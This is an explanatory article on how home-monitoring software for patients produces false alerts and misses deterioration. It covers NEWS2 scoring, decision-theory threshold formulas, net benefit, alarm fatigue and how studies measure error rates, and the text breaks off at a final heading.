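# False alerts and missed deterioration in AI monitoring of patients at home

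## How patients are monitored at home and how an alert can be wrong

Remote patient monitoring means measuring a patient's pulse, blood pressure, weight or other signs outside hospital and sending the results to clinical staff elsewhere. Health services use it for people who are acutely ill but can stay at home, people who have just left hospital, and people with long-term illnesses such as heart failure. Staff cannot watch every reading as it arrives, so software compares the readings with a threshold and sends an alert when a patient may be deteriorating. The software can send an alert when the patient is not deteriorating (a false alert) or fail to send one before a patient deteriorates (a missed deterioration). Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other, so a service has to decide how much each one matters.

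### The settings

NHS England's *Virtual wards operational framework* defines a virtual ward as a substitute for acute hospital care, provided in the patient's own home or care home, normally for up to 14 days. Staff must check nearly every patient at least daily, with tools such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which combines vital signs into a score from 0 to 20. The ward needs staff from 8am to 8pm, seven days a week, and overnight cover is arranged locally.

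Patients monitored at home often take their own readings. Scott, Winterborn and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical acuity and National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) of remotely monitored patients*, followed 2,533 virtual ward admissions in and around Bristol, with a median age of 73 and a median stay of 10 days. The patients measure their breathing rate, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and oxygen saturation (how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen), usually up to three times a day, and enter the results on a phone or tablet. Some also get regular visits, while others see a clinician in person only if their readings or their answers to a symptom questionnaire suggest a need.

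NHS England treats "hospital at home" as another name for a virtual ward. Haywood (2026), in *A UK guide for the implementation of Hospital at Home training placements*, reserves the term for services that replace an acute admission and excludes virtual wards. One such service in Oxford sends someone to the patient daily during the acute phase, with blood tests, ultrasound and intravenous drugs. The American programme under Medicare, the public insurance for older people, requires two home visits a day by clinical staff, according to MedPAC (2024). Congress has extended that programme to September 30, 2030, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Consolidated Appropriations Act 2026 Section by Section*. Hospital wards usually check vital signs every four to eight hours. Whitehead and Conley (2023), in *The Next Frontier of Remote Patient Monitoring*, argue that with only two required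 checks a day, hospital at home is often limited to less ill patients, and that remote readings could fill the gap.

After discharge, wearable sensors can do much of the monitoring. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026) monitored 98 medical patients in Copenhagen for up to eight days. A chest patch recorded heart and breathing rates, a wrist device recorded oxygen saturation, and a cuff measured blood pressure every hour.

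Heart failure is the condition researchers have studied most, accounting for about two thirds of the 28 studies reviewed in *The Value of Remote Vital Signs Monitoring in Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Cheng, Tan and colleagues, 2025). A failing heart lets fluid build up, so patients commonly weigh themselves every day as well as taking their pulse and blood pressure, and may do so for months or years. Some instead have an implanted device, such as a pressure sensor in the artery to the lungs, that sends measurements from home. In half of the reviewed studies, abnormal results went only to nurses.

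Home care differs from all of these because the observer is usually not a clinician. An aide who comes to help with washing, dressing or meals answers a short questionnaire on a phone about whether the person ate, walked as usual or seemed confused. Software turns the answers into a risk score, and a nurse or coordinator receives any alert. New observations come only when an aide visits.

### From a reading to a decision

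In the Copenhagen study, a wrist device measured oxygen saturation with each heartbeat and sent the values by Bluetooth to a tablet in the home, which forwarded them over the mobile network to the hospital's server. The researchers discarded known error codes and impossible values, and kept only the highest saturation in each five-minute window because movement tends to produce falsely low readings. The system then issued an alert if saturation stayed at or below 92% for an hour, 88% for ten minutes, or 80% for one minute.

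Sigvardt and colleagues compared how many alerts different processing methods would produce. With no cleaning, the median was 74 per patient per day. Removing artefacts reduced it to 67, and adding the rules on depth and duration, which ignore mild or brief deviations, reduced it to 5.

Staff then decide how to respond. In Bristol, they phone the patient about an implausible value, ask about symptoms and have the patient repeat the measurement. *Hospital Is Not the Home* (Wilkes, Kramer and colleagues, 2024), written by employees of the monitoring company Best Buy Health, describes an American programme for 30 patients after cell therapy for cancer. Over four months, nurses made 1,102 calls in response to 670 alarms. If a call does not resolve the concern, the clinician can arrange a visit or send the patient to hospital.

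A fixed rule sends an alert when one measurement crosses a limit, sometimes only if it stays there for a set time. A score such as NEWS2 gives points for several measurements and compares the total with a threshold, so several mild abnormalities can trigger an alert together. A machine-learning model derives its own weights from past patients' records and typically produces a probability of deterioration, but someone still has to choose the probability at which to send an alert. A nurse can see at once why a fixed rule sent an alert, while a complex model may be what *Using Machine Learning to Improve Patient Safety* (Feske-Kirby, Whittington and McGaffigan, 2022) calls a "black box", which people cannot readily interpret.

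Alarm limits can also be set for each patient. Wilkes and colleagues report a study of 28 hospital patients in which an alarm based on each patient's usual temperature went off a median of 184 minutes before nurses noticed the change, compared with 22 minutes for a fixed temperature limit.

### NEWS2, item by item

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman is at home with a chest infection. Her NEWS points follow the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

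| Item | Her reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 per minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

None of these readings is alarming alone, but a total of 6 passes one of the score's three hospital triggers. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets out what each requires:

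- **3 points in any single item** (not a total of 3): the nurse informs the medical team, who review the patient, and staff repeat the measurements at least hourly.
- **A total of 5 or more:** the nurse requests an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness, again with at least hourly measurements.
- **A total of 7 or more:** a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment, and monitoring becomes continuous.

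The total is sensitive to small errors. If the woman had counted 20 breaths instead of 22, she would have scored 4, below the urgent trigger. Scott and colleagues describe breathing rate as often poorly recorded. New confusion would have added 3 points and taken her to 9, but no cuff or finger clip can detect it.

Choosing the wrong oxygen scale can also cause errors. NEWS2 has a second scale for patients whose lung disease leaves them with too much carbon dioxide in the blood and whose target saturation is lower. A saturation of 90% scores 0 on that scale but 3 on the ordinary one, and a score of 3 is enough for a trigger by itself.

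A patient who takes three readings a day cannot follow a rule that calls for hourly ones. Greer, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Vital Sign Monitoring in Acutely Unwell Hospital at Home Patients*, argue that services need thresholds developed for the home. In Bristol, the score was little better than chance at identifying patients who would go into hospital.

### What changes outside hospital

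A ward nurse who sees an odd reading can look at the patient. A fast pulse may mean only that the patient has just stood up or had bad news. Remote clinicians lack that context, and they also see more variation in readings. Wilkes and colleagues examined home blood pressure data from 5,418 patients and found that about a fifth of systolic readings differed by more than 20 mmHg from the previous day's.

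Movement also disturbs the sensors. In *Data availability and usability of a remote device for vital sign monitoring*, Jonkers, de Groot and colleagues (2026) had patients of a Dutch hospital wear an upper-arm sensor on the ward and then at home. Pulse data were available 87% of the time on the ward and 77% at home. The availability of oxygen data fell from 48% to 39%. At home, the sensor supplied oxygen readings for about half the time patients spent resting but only a fifth of the time they spent on light activity such as housework. The longest gap in the data was 19.3 hours.

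Serious events are also rarer, because services tend to select patients who are stable enough to stay at home. In Bristol, 7% of admissions ended with the patient going into hospital.

Help also takes time to arrive. The California Hospital Association summarises the American programme's rule as requiring emergency personnel at the home within 30 minutes. That is a long time for someone who has stopped breathing properly, which is a reason to alert earlier and so to set a lower threshold. But Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, point out that false alarms may also be a greater burden when the patient is harder to reach, which favours a higher threshold.

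### Four outcomes

Every decision to alert or not has one of four outcomes. The table below covers 1,000 hypothetical virtual ward stays in which 70 patients deteriorate, to match the rate at which Bristol patients returned to hospital. The alert's performance is invented.

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 56 true alerts | 93 false alerts |
| **No alert** | 14 missed deteriorations | 837 correctly without an alert |

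Four measures follow:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of deteriorations that an alert preceded: 56 of 70, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without deterioration who had no alert: 837 of 930, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of alerts that are true: 56 of 149, or 38%.
- **Base rate** is how often deterioration occurs among those monitored in a stated period: here 70 in 1,000 stays, or 7%.

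PPV depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that the system makes a new decision each day and that each stay lasts ten days, so that there are now 10,000 patient-days, of which only 70 precede a deterioration. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the system sends 56 true alerts and 993 false ones, and the PPV drops to about 5%, even though the sensor and the rule are no worse. A nurse may therefore find that about 19 alerts in 20 are false even when the system has a specificity of 90%.

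### Alerts that lead nowhere

Some of those alerts are false for technical reasons, because the patch has come loose, the tablet has lost its connection, or an arm movement has looked like a fall in oxygen. The review *From perception to response* describes a hospital study of a wearable sensor that produced 972 alerts, of which 878 were technical or system alerts. Two reviewers judged the other 94 against patients' records and found 33 true, 41 false and 20 impossible to classify. Better sensors and cleaning can reduce technical alerts, and software can resolve many before a clinician sees them.

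An alert can also be based on a correct reading but give the clinician nothing useful to do. Wilkes and colleagues describe a man in his nineties, at home with a leg infection, whose oxygen fell repeatedly during sleep. A nurse rang his caregiver, who woke him and sat him up, and his oxygen recovered. A sleep study later confirmed sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops at night, but the finding was unlikely to affect his overall prognosis. The sensor was accurate, so a better one would not have prevented the alert. The alert counts as false if deterioration is defined as a worsening of the illness that put him under care, but not if it is defined as low oxygen.

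### Three ways to miss a deterioration

**No reading was taken.** In the Oxford study, Greer and colleagues gave patients a chest patch, which needed no effort from them, and asked them to use an oximeter, a blood pressure cuff and a thermometer themselves. The patch supplied a heart rate in 89% of four-hour periods, while the oximeter supplied a reading in 58% of 12-hour daytime periods and 27% of 12-hour night-time periods. Scott and colleagues suggest that illness itself may cause some gaps, because patients who feel acutely unwell may go straight to hospital without taking another set of readings. In Bristol, 41% of eligible admissions had no digital readings, largely because staff kept the equipment for patients who could use it and monitored most of the others in person.

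A reading may raise no alert because the threshold is too strict or because the illness doesn't show in the signs that the system measures. Cheng and colleagues summarise a series of 20 patients who returned to hospital from a hospital-at-home programme after cell therapy for blood cancer. Alerts preceded 13 of the returns. Four patients had sent no readings or too few to be useful. The other three came back with pancreatitis, severe pain and a rising blood marker of inflammation, which may not affect the pulse or temperature at first.

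Filtering can also remove a warning. Three of the Copenhagen patients had a serious event during monitoring or within a day of its end. The unfiltered data gave 17, 22 and 34 alerts in the 24 hours before these events, and the filtered data gave 0, 3 and 8. However, the median patient had 74 unfiltered alerts a day, so the alerts that the filter removed may have been noise that happened to come before an event.

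**Nobody acted on the alert in time.** The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) is based on the premise that a patient's outcome depends on early detection, a timely response and a competent response. An alert provides only early detection. In the American cell therapy programme, 63% of the nurses' calls fell outside clinic hours. In Copenhagen, alerts peaked at around 7pm, an hour before the end of the minimum staffed hours on an English virtual ward. Sensitivity does not capture this failure, because an alert at 3am still counts as a true alert even if nobody opens it until breakfast.

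## What decision theory says about where to set the threshold

In the hypothetical virtual ward above, the software caught 56 of 70 deteriorations and sent 93 false alerts. Decision theory gives a formula for setting the threshold, based on a judgement of how bad each kind of error is.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a patient has probability p of deteriorating. If the patient is going to deteriorate, an alert brings a benefit, B. If not, the alert is false and has a cost, C. On average an alert gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it is worth sending when the gain is larger than the loss. That happens when p is above the threshold p*:

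p* = C / (C + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, which is the number of false alerts that are as bad as failing to alert on one real deterioration. A ratio of 19 gives a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. Among 20 patients who each have a 5% risk, on average one will deteriorate and 19 will not, so alerting on all 20 does as much good as harm. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%.

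The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this reasoning in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. They extended it to diagnostic tests in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980).

B is easy to overestimate because it is the harm that the alert avoids, which is usually much less than the harm of the deterioration. Suppose that a deterioration is as bad as 200 unnecessary phone calls. If a call always prevented it, B would be 200 calls and the threshold would be 0.5%. If calls prevent one deterioration in four, B is 50 and the threshold rises to 2%. If alerts arrive overnight and nobody opens them until morning, calls might prevent only one in 20, so B would be 10 and the threshold 9%. A service that responds badly should therefore send fewer alerts, even though its patients are in just as much danger. *Threshold analysis*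 (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the original rule in a similar way by including the risk that treatment fails.

B can also be close to zero when the reading is correct, as with the man in his nineties who had sleep apnoea, or with a patient who would have phoned the ward an hour later anyway.

When help is slow to arrive, a given alert does less good, so B falls and the threshold p* rises. But slow help is also a reason to alert earlier, and an earlier alert may have a larger B. The formula assumes B is fixed, so a service using it has to estimate B at the lead time each threshold would give.

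### Finding the threshold on a ROC curve

Published studies often report a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of non-deteriorating patients who get a false alert (1 minus specificity). Each point on the curve is one possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves up and to the right, adding true alerts in proportion to the base rate and false alerts in proportion to everyone else. The curve usually flattens along the way, so each extra true alert costs more false ones. The best point is where the slope has fallen to:

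slope = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C / B)

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive this formula by setting the gain from a tiny change in threshold equal to the loss. The first factor is the ratio of patients who don't deteriorate to those who do, so it is large when deterioration is rare. At a base rate of 1% it is 99, and if missing a deterioration is 20 times as bad as a false alert, the slope should be about 5. The ROC curve is that steep only near the bottom left, where the software sends few alerts and misses many patients who deteriorate.

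Researchers who don't want to name a cost ratio often choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, known as the Youden index criterion. On a smooth ROC curve, that threshold is where the slope is 1, and choosing it amounts to assuming that the cost ratio equals (1 − base rate) / base rate. For the virtual ward in the example, the assumed ratio is 13 if the software makes one decision per stay and 142 if it makes one per day, even though the patients and the harms are the same.

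Rousson and Zumbrunn show how much this can matter using data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The Youden index put the cut-off for their model at a risk of 30.6%. For a doctor or patient whose own p* was much higher or lower, this cut-off was worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

Another popular criterion is the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against PPV and also leaves out the consequences of each type of error. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes an intensive care model whose threshold maximises F1. At that threshold, the model catches 26.6% of deteriorations and sends about three false alerts for every true one. An intensive care unit might well accept far more than three false alerts per true one to catch some of the 73% it misses.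 The paper acknowledges that the right threshold depends on the setting and on the consequences of each type of error.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The formula gives the best threshold for a well-calibrated risk estimate. It doesn't show whether using the software is better than doing without it. For that, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts among n patients:

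net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

The factor p*/(1 − p*) equals C/B, so each false alert subtracts that fraction of a true one. With a cost ratio of 19, the virtual ward's net benefit is 0.056 − 0.093/19, or 0.051. Its alerts are worth the same as 51 true alerts and no false ones per 1,000 stays.

Never alerting has a net benefit of zero. Alerting on every patient catches all 70 deteriorations but produces 930 false alerts, for a net benefit of 0.021. So the software is better than either alternative at this weighting of missed deteriorations against false alerts.

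A decision curve repeats the comparison across a range of p*. In the example, the software does best when p* is between about 1.6% and 38%, that is, when a miss is as bad as 1.7 to 60 false alerts. If a miss is worse than 60 false alerts, the ward would do better to contact everyone. That is a plausible policy, since English virtual wards already have to check nearly every patient daily.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls a model "clinically harmful" if it does worse than the better of these two alternatives at even one threshold. Taken literally, this definition would also cover the virtual ward's software, which does worse outside the range just given. The test is informative only at thresholds a service might plausibly choose.

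### A worked example: three cut-offs for heart failure

TriageHF is an algorithm that calculates a risk score for patients with implanted heart devices from daily measurements, including signs of fluid in the chest, night heart rate, physical activity and irregular rhythms. Cowie, Sarkar and colleagues (2013), in *Development and validation of an integrated diagnostic algorithm*, tested it on past data from 1,310 patients. Every 30 days they took each patient's highest score from the previous month, then checked whether the patient went into hospital with heart failure in the next 30 days. *Algorithm-based remote monitoring of heart failure risk data* (Kenny, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for the British health service, lists the resulting sensitivity and specificity at three cut-offs.

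The table below applies those figures to 10,000 patient-months, assuming a base rate of 1%, or 100 admissions. A false alert here is a month in which the score reached the cut-off and no admission followed.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Admissions caught | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.0% | 90.2% | 46 | 970 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 68.7% | 71.6% | 69 | 2,812 | 2.4% |
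| 5% | 82.8% | 45.8% | 83 | 5,366 | 1.5% |

Lowering the cut-off from 20% to 10% catches about 23 more admissions and produces 1,841 more false alerts, or **81 for each extra admission caught**. Lowering it again to 5% catches another 14 and produces 2,554 more false alerts, or **181 for each**. The decision to lower a threshold should depend only on these extra admissions and false alerts. The average at the 10% cut-off is lower, at 41 false alerts per admission caught, because it includes the easy cases that the 20% cut-off already catches.

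The same arithmetic shows which cost ratio would justify each choice:

| A missed alert is as bad as | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 21 false alerts | No alerts |
| 21 to 81 | 20% cut-off |
| 81 to 181 | 10% cut-off |
| 181 to 264 | 5% cut-off |
| More than 264 | Contact every patient every month |

These limits depend on the base rate. In Cowie and colleagues' data, an admission followed 0.9% of patient-months in the group they used to develop the score and 1.5% in the group they used to test it. The two steps add about 54 and 120 false alerts per extra admission caught if the rate is 1.5%, and about 90 and 201 if it is 0.9%.

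The best cut-off also depends on how often acting on an alert prevents an admission. Suppose a service considers one admission as bad as 400 false alerts. If acting on an alert prevents half of admissions, B is worth 200 false alerts and the 5% cut-off is best. If it prevents a quarter, B is 100 and the 10% cut-off is best. If it prevents a tenth, B is 40 and the 20% cut-off is best. Accuracy studies cannot settle which of these is right, because they do not measure what happens when someone responds to an alert.

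If each false alert takes a nurse ten minutes, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% takes 13.5 hours of nursing time for each extra admission caught. If acting on alerts prevents a quarter of these admissions, it takes 54 hours for each one prevented. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% takes about 121 hours.

Cowie and colleagues set the cut-off for their high-risk group at the first natural break in the scores after the top 10%. They then split the rest into two groups of similar size, so that fewer than 0.5% of the months in the lower group led to an admission. They did not weigh the harm of missed deterioration against the harm of false alerts in choosing these cut-offs. A clinic that uses the 20% cut-off as its alert threshold still accepts a ratio between those harms, even if nobody there has considered it.

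### Separate thresholds for a call, a visit and an admission

The formula has so far been applied to a single response to an alert, but a nurse can phone, send someone to the home or arrange an admission. Each response has its own cost and benefit, so the formula gives a threshold for each. The figures below are invented, and their unit is the cost of one unnecessary phone call. Each row counts only the cost and benefit that its response adds to the one in the row above.

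| Response | Cost if unneeded | Benefit if needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Home visit | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Admission | 150 | 150 | 50% |

In Cowie and colleagues' test data, heart failure admissions followed 0.6% of months with scores of 5% or less, 1.3% of months with scores between 5% and 20%, and 6.8% of months with higher scores. With these invented costs, only patients in the highest group would get a call. Scores above 40%, which occurred in 2% of months, preceded an admission 14.2% of the time, which is often enough to justify a visit. No score came close to justifying an admission by itself. Cowie and colleagues also warn against basing treatment on a high score alone, which they say led to over-reaction in an earlier trial of implanted sensors.

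A phone call also provides information, as a diagnostic test does. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper sets two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

Suppose that 75% of patients who are heading for a hospital admission report breathlessness when a nurse phones, and so do 15% of other patients. If a patient with a 6.8% risk of admission reports breathlessness, the risk rises to about 27% and the patient should get a visit. If the patient doesn't report it, the risk falls to about 2% and the patient doesn't need one. The call is useful here because the answer changes the decision. If the nurse would send someone either way, the call would only delay the visit.

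Tiers make it harder to judge the software as a whole. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) points out that the net benefits of two responses cannot simply be added, because the unit for each is the benefit of that particular response to one patient who needs it. The paper's example is a heart risk score that guides both statin prescriptions and a lifestyle programme. If the programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit has to be halved before it is added to that of statins. A home monitoring service would similarly need to decide how much a useful call is worth relative to a useful visit.

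### When staff cannot answer every alert

A false alert also does more harm when staff are busy. It takes up ten minutes of a nurse's time, which may mean that nobody gets to a true alert if the nurse is already behind.

Suppose the heart failure team can respond to 1,000 alerts in every 10,000 patient-months. The 20% cut-off produces 1,016 alerts, so the team reaches nearly all of them, including about 45 of the 46 flagged patients who are heading for an admission. The 10% cut-off produces 2,880 alerts. If the team picks 1,000 of those at random, it reaches only about 24 patients heading for an admission. At the 5% cut-off it reaches about 15. The more sensitive settings detect more deteriorations, but the team reaches fewer of the patients who are deteriorating.

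Sorting the alerts by risk would avoid most of this loss, since the 1,000 highest-scoring patients are much the same at every cut-off. But a nurse who must handle alerts as they arrive cannot know whether a more urgent one will come an hour later.

In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) work out the best threshold when capacity is limited and people do not always respond to an alert. In their main example, 100 people compete for 20 places. Each has a 10% chance of asking for a place without an alert and a 60% chance with one. The software ranks them perfectly by need, but the places go at random to people who ask.

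| Share who get an alert | Expected requests | Places filled | Places going to people who need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

The last column follows from the average need that Chan and colleagues assume in each group. Alerting on too few people leaves places empty. Alerting on slightly more people than the service can handle helps a little, because the extra people with alerts take places from people who asked without an alert and need them less. Beyond that, the additional people with alerts have less need and take places from people who need them more. In this example, the result barely changes between 20% and 40%, so a moderate error in the threshold would hardly matter.

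In a simulation based on sepsis alerts from eight New York hospitals, Chan and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 could also do up to 22.8% better than one with an AUC of 0.826. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that a service with limited staff would never use.

The model applies to home monitoring if "asking for a place" is read as a nurse deciding to contact a patient, which nurses also do without an alert. If alerts were the only reason for contact, the best policy in the model would be simpler, with nurses filling the available time with the highest-risk patients. In either case the threshold should change when staffing does, so a ward with six nurses by day and one at night has a reason to use separate day and night thresholds.

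### When frequent alerts weaken the response

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received too many, or too many false ones. Unlike a shortage of time, it can continue on a quiet day. A false alert therefore takes up time and also reduces the chance that someone will act on the next true alert.

The heart failure example shows how large the effect would have to be. The response rates below are invented.

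| Cut-off | Alerts per 10,000 patient-months | Admissions caught | Share of alerts that staff act on | Admissions caught and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,016 | 46 | 90% | 41 |
| 10% | 2,880 | 69 | 55% | 38 |
| 5% | 5,449 | 83 | 35% | 29 |

The 5% cut-off detects almost twice as many admissions as the 20% cut-off, but staff act on fewer of them. Starting from a 90% response rate, moving to the 10% cut-off means staff act on fewer admissions if the rate falls below 60%, and moving to the 5% cut-off does the same if it falls below 50%. These break-even points don't depend on the invented figures for the two lower cut-offs. Even above them, a service would have to decide whether the few additional admissions are worth the thousands of additional alerts.

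Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, analyse the same problem for weather warnings. In their model, people are more likely to comply when the threshold for issuing a warning is higher, because fewer warnings are false. When protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents, the standard rule is to warn whenever the risk exceeds 1%. If people are mildly intolerant of false alarms, about 40% would comply with warnings issued at that threshold. The best threshold is then around 30%, which raises compliance to about 79% and cuts the expected cost by more than half.

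That result holds when forecasts of high risk are fairly common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, choosing a better threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can rarely give. Home monitoring may be closer to this situation, since even the highest TriageHF scores preceded an admission only 14% of the time. If staff already distrust the alerts, raising the threshold may not help much, and the service may need better predictions instead.

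How much alarm fatigue reduces responses to alerts is less certain than these models might suggest. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and links high override rates to frequent and low-quality alerts. But clinicians should override false alerts, so a high rate doesn't show that they have stopped paying attention. Researchers have studied the effect in weather forecasting for decades, but *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes its existence as still debatable. Some experiments have found that false alarms affected compliance so little that reducing them would not noticeably improve it.

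The cause of the fatigue also matters. Roulston and Smith assume that fatigue depends on the share of warnings that are false. If it depends instead on the total number of alerts, merging repeated alerts about the same patient would help even if the share of false ones stayed the same. A service could check this by recording how quickly staff respond to true alerts before and after it changes a threshold.

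### Limits of the formula

**The two errors affect different people.** A false alert takes a nurse's time and may wake a patient or lead to needless treatment, while a missed deterioration harms the patient and often the family. The formula adds these harms together as if one person bore them all. Rousson and Zumbrunn describe the cost ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Someone who lives alone and fears dying unnoticed may want a much lower threshold than someone who dreads going back to hospital.

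Patients with similar thresholds may have very different amounts at stake. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine one group for whom a diagnosis hardly matters, with a best threshold of 10%, and another for whom it is a matter of life and death, with a best threshold of 11%. A simple average would count both groups equally, although nearly all the benefit and harm is in the second. The same problem arises if a monitoring service judges its software by pooling patients recovering from a mild infection with patients who have severe heart failure.

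**The harms have no common unit.** Minutes of staff time, a night of disturbed sleep, an unnecessary diuretic and a death must all be weighed in one ratio. Net benefit doesn't require a separate value for each harm, but someone still has to state the ratio, and researchers have tried to obtain it from surveys and cost models. The ratio often doesn't need to be exact. In the heart failure example, a nurse who puts it at 30 and a patient who puts it at 70 should both choose the 20% cut-off. Their choices would differ only if one of them put the ratio above 81 or below 21.

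**A risk score may not be a probability.** The formula requires the patient's actual risk. TriageHF scores look like percentages, but months with scores above 20% led to an admission only 6.8% of the time in the test data and 2.3% of the time in the development data. If a clinic judges a missed admission to be 19 times as bad as a false alert, its p* is 5%. If it then sets the software to alert at a score of 5%, it would catch 83 admissions and send 5,366 false alerts, with the assumed base rate of 1%. By the clinic's own ratio, those false alerts are as bad as 282 missed admissions, so it would do better to switch the alerts off. Counting the true and false alerts at each cut-off, as in the worked example, avoids this mistake, but the counts have to come from patients like the clinic's own.

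**Successful treatment can look like a false alert.** If a nurse responds to an alert by adjusting a patient's drugs and the patient stays at home, a study that defines deterioration as hospital admission will record the alert as false. The formula requires the patient's risk without the alert, which records from a service that already acts on alerts will tend to understate. *The threshold model revisited* identifies a related problem. When the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, the classic formula counts that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. Much of the research on home monitoring uses hospital admission both to define deterioration and as the outcome to prevent.

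## How error rates are measured, and why the figures are hard to compare

To use the threshold formula, a service needs to know how many true and false alerts its software sends and how many deteriorations it misses. Researchers get these counts by matching alerts with what later happened to the patients. They must decide what counts as a deterioration, how soon it must follow the alert, and whether ten alerts about one patient count once or ten times. These choices can change the same software's PPV threefold.

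### What counts as deterioration

Hospital studies mostly measure deterioration by death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care. Death and cardiac arrest are easy to record, but *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process* describes them as very late signs of deterioration. Transfers also depend on the doctor's opinion, the patient's wishes, local rules and the number of free beds. Hospital admission, the usual outcome in home monitoring, has similar problems. For example, someone who lives alone may be admitted for an infection that a person with a caregiver would recover from at home.

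A broader definition counts an alert as true if it led to a change in treatment. Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, followed 1,529 patients on two Dutch hospital wards. Only 68 died, had emergency surgery or went to intensive care, but staff took 2,749 "clinical actions", such as unplanned drug changes and consultations. Patients with more actions were more likely to have one of those three outcomes. Many more alerts could count as true under this definition, including any that led to a drug change the patient didn't need.

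Clinicians can also judge each alert afterwards. In *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care*, two lung specialists separately reviewed the patient's chart after every alert to judge whether the alert had led to a faster assessment, an unplanned test or a change in treatment. An alert that led only to an unplanned blood test with a normal result would meet these criteria, but it would be a false alert in a study that counts hospital admissions.

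### Patients or alerts

P-WIN is a machine-learning model that predicts deterioration in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran it on 1,005 patients for 90 days. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was 12% when they counted admissions and 4% when they counted individual alerts. The 12% figure is how often a child who has had an alert goes on to deteriorate as predicted. At 4%, a nurse answering the alerts would see about 24 false ones for every true one.

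AUC also depends on the unit of analysis. For a widely used sepsis model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay and 0.62 per prediction. It is easier to predict which patients will develop sepsis than to also predict when they will develop it.

### Time windows, repeats and gaps

Tweedy and colleagues counted an alert as true if the child deteriorated between 1 and 24 hours later. An alert 30 minutes before the event left too little time to act, and one 30 hours before counted as false. Of the 62 admissions with a deterioration, 41 had an alert at least an hour before the first deterioration, but only 36 had one between 1 and 24 hours before it. Sensitivity for first events was therefore 58%, and would have been 66% without the 24-hour limit.

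A longer window after each alert makes both sensitivity and PPV look better, because more events fall within it. If alerts are as frequent as the unfiltered ones in Copenhagen, almost any event will have some alerts before it by chance.

Researchers sometimes count hits and misses over different periods. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* counts an alert as true if it comes 12 to 24 hours before the deterioration, but counts a missing alert as a miss only in the last 12 hours. A score below the threshold 18 hours before the event is therefore neither a hit nor a miss. The resulting sensitivity can't be compared with P-WIN's.

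Repeated alerts about one patient can inflate the count of false alerts. P-WIN sends no further alerts about a patient for 12 hours after each one, but some children still had an alert about every 12 hours for the three days before they deteriorated. Of these six alerts, about two fall in the 24-hour window and the other four count as false, even though the child did deteriorate. Repeated events can also distort the figures, because a single crisis could count as many successful predictions. The unit recorded 363 deterioration events in 70 patients, but Tweedy and colleagues analysed only 99, leaving out those in the first hour of a stay and those within 24 hours of an earlier event.

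**Missing data.** In the cell therapy series, alerts preceded 13 of 20 returns to hospital, a sensitivity of 65%. Excluding the four patients with too few readings would raise this to 81%. The higher figure shows how well the software performs when it has enough readings, but a service that wants to know how many of its patients are protected needs the lower one.

### Why accuracy and AUC can look good

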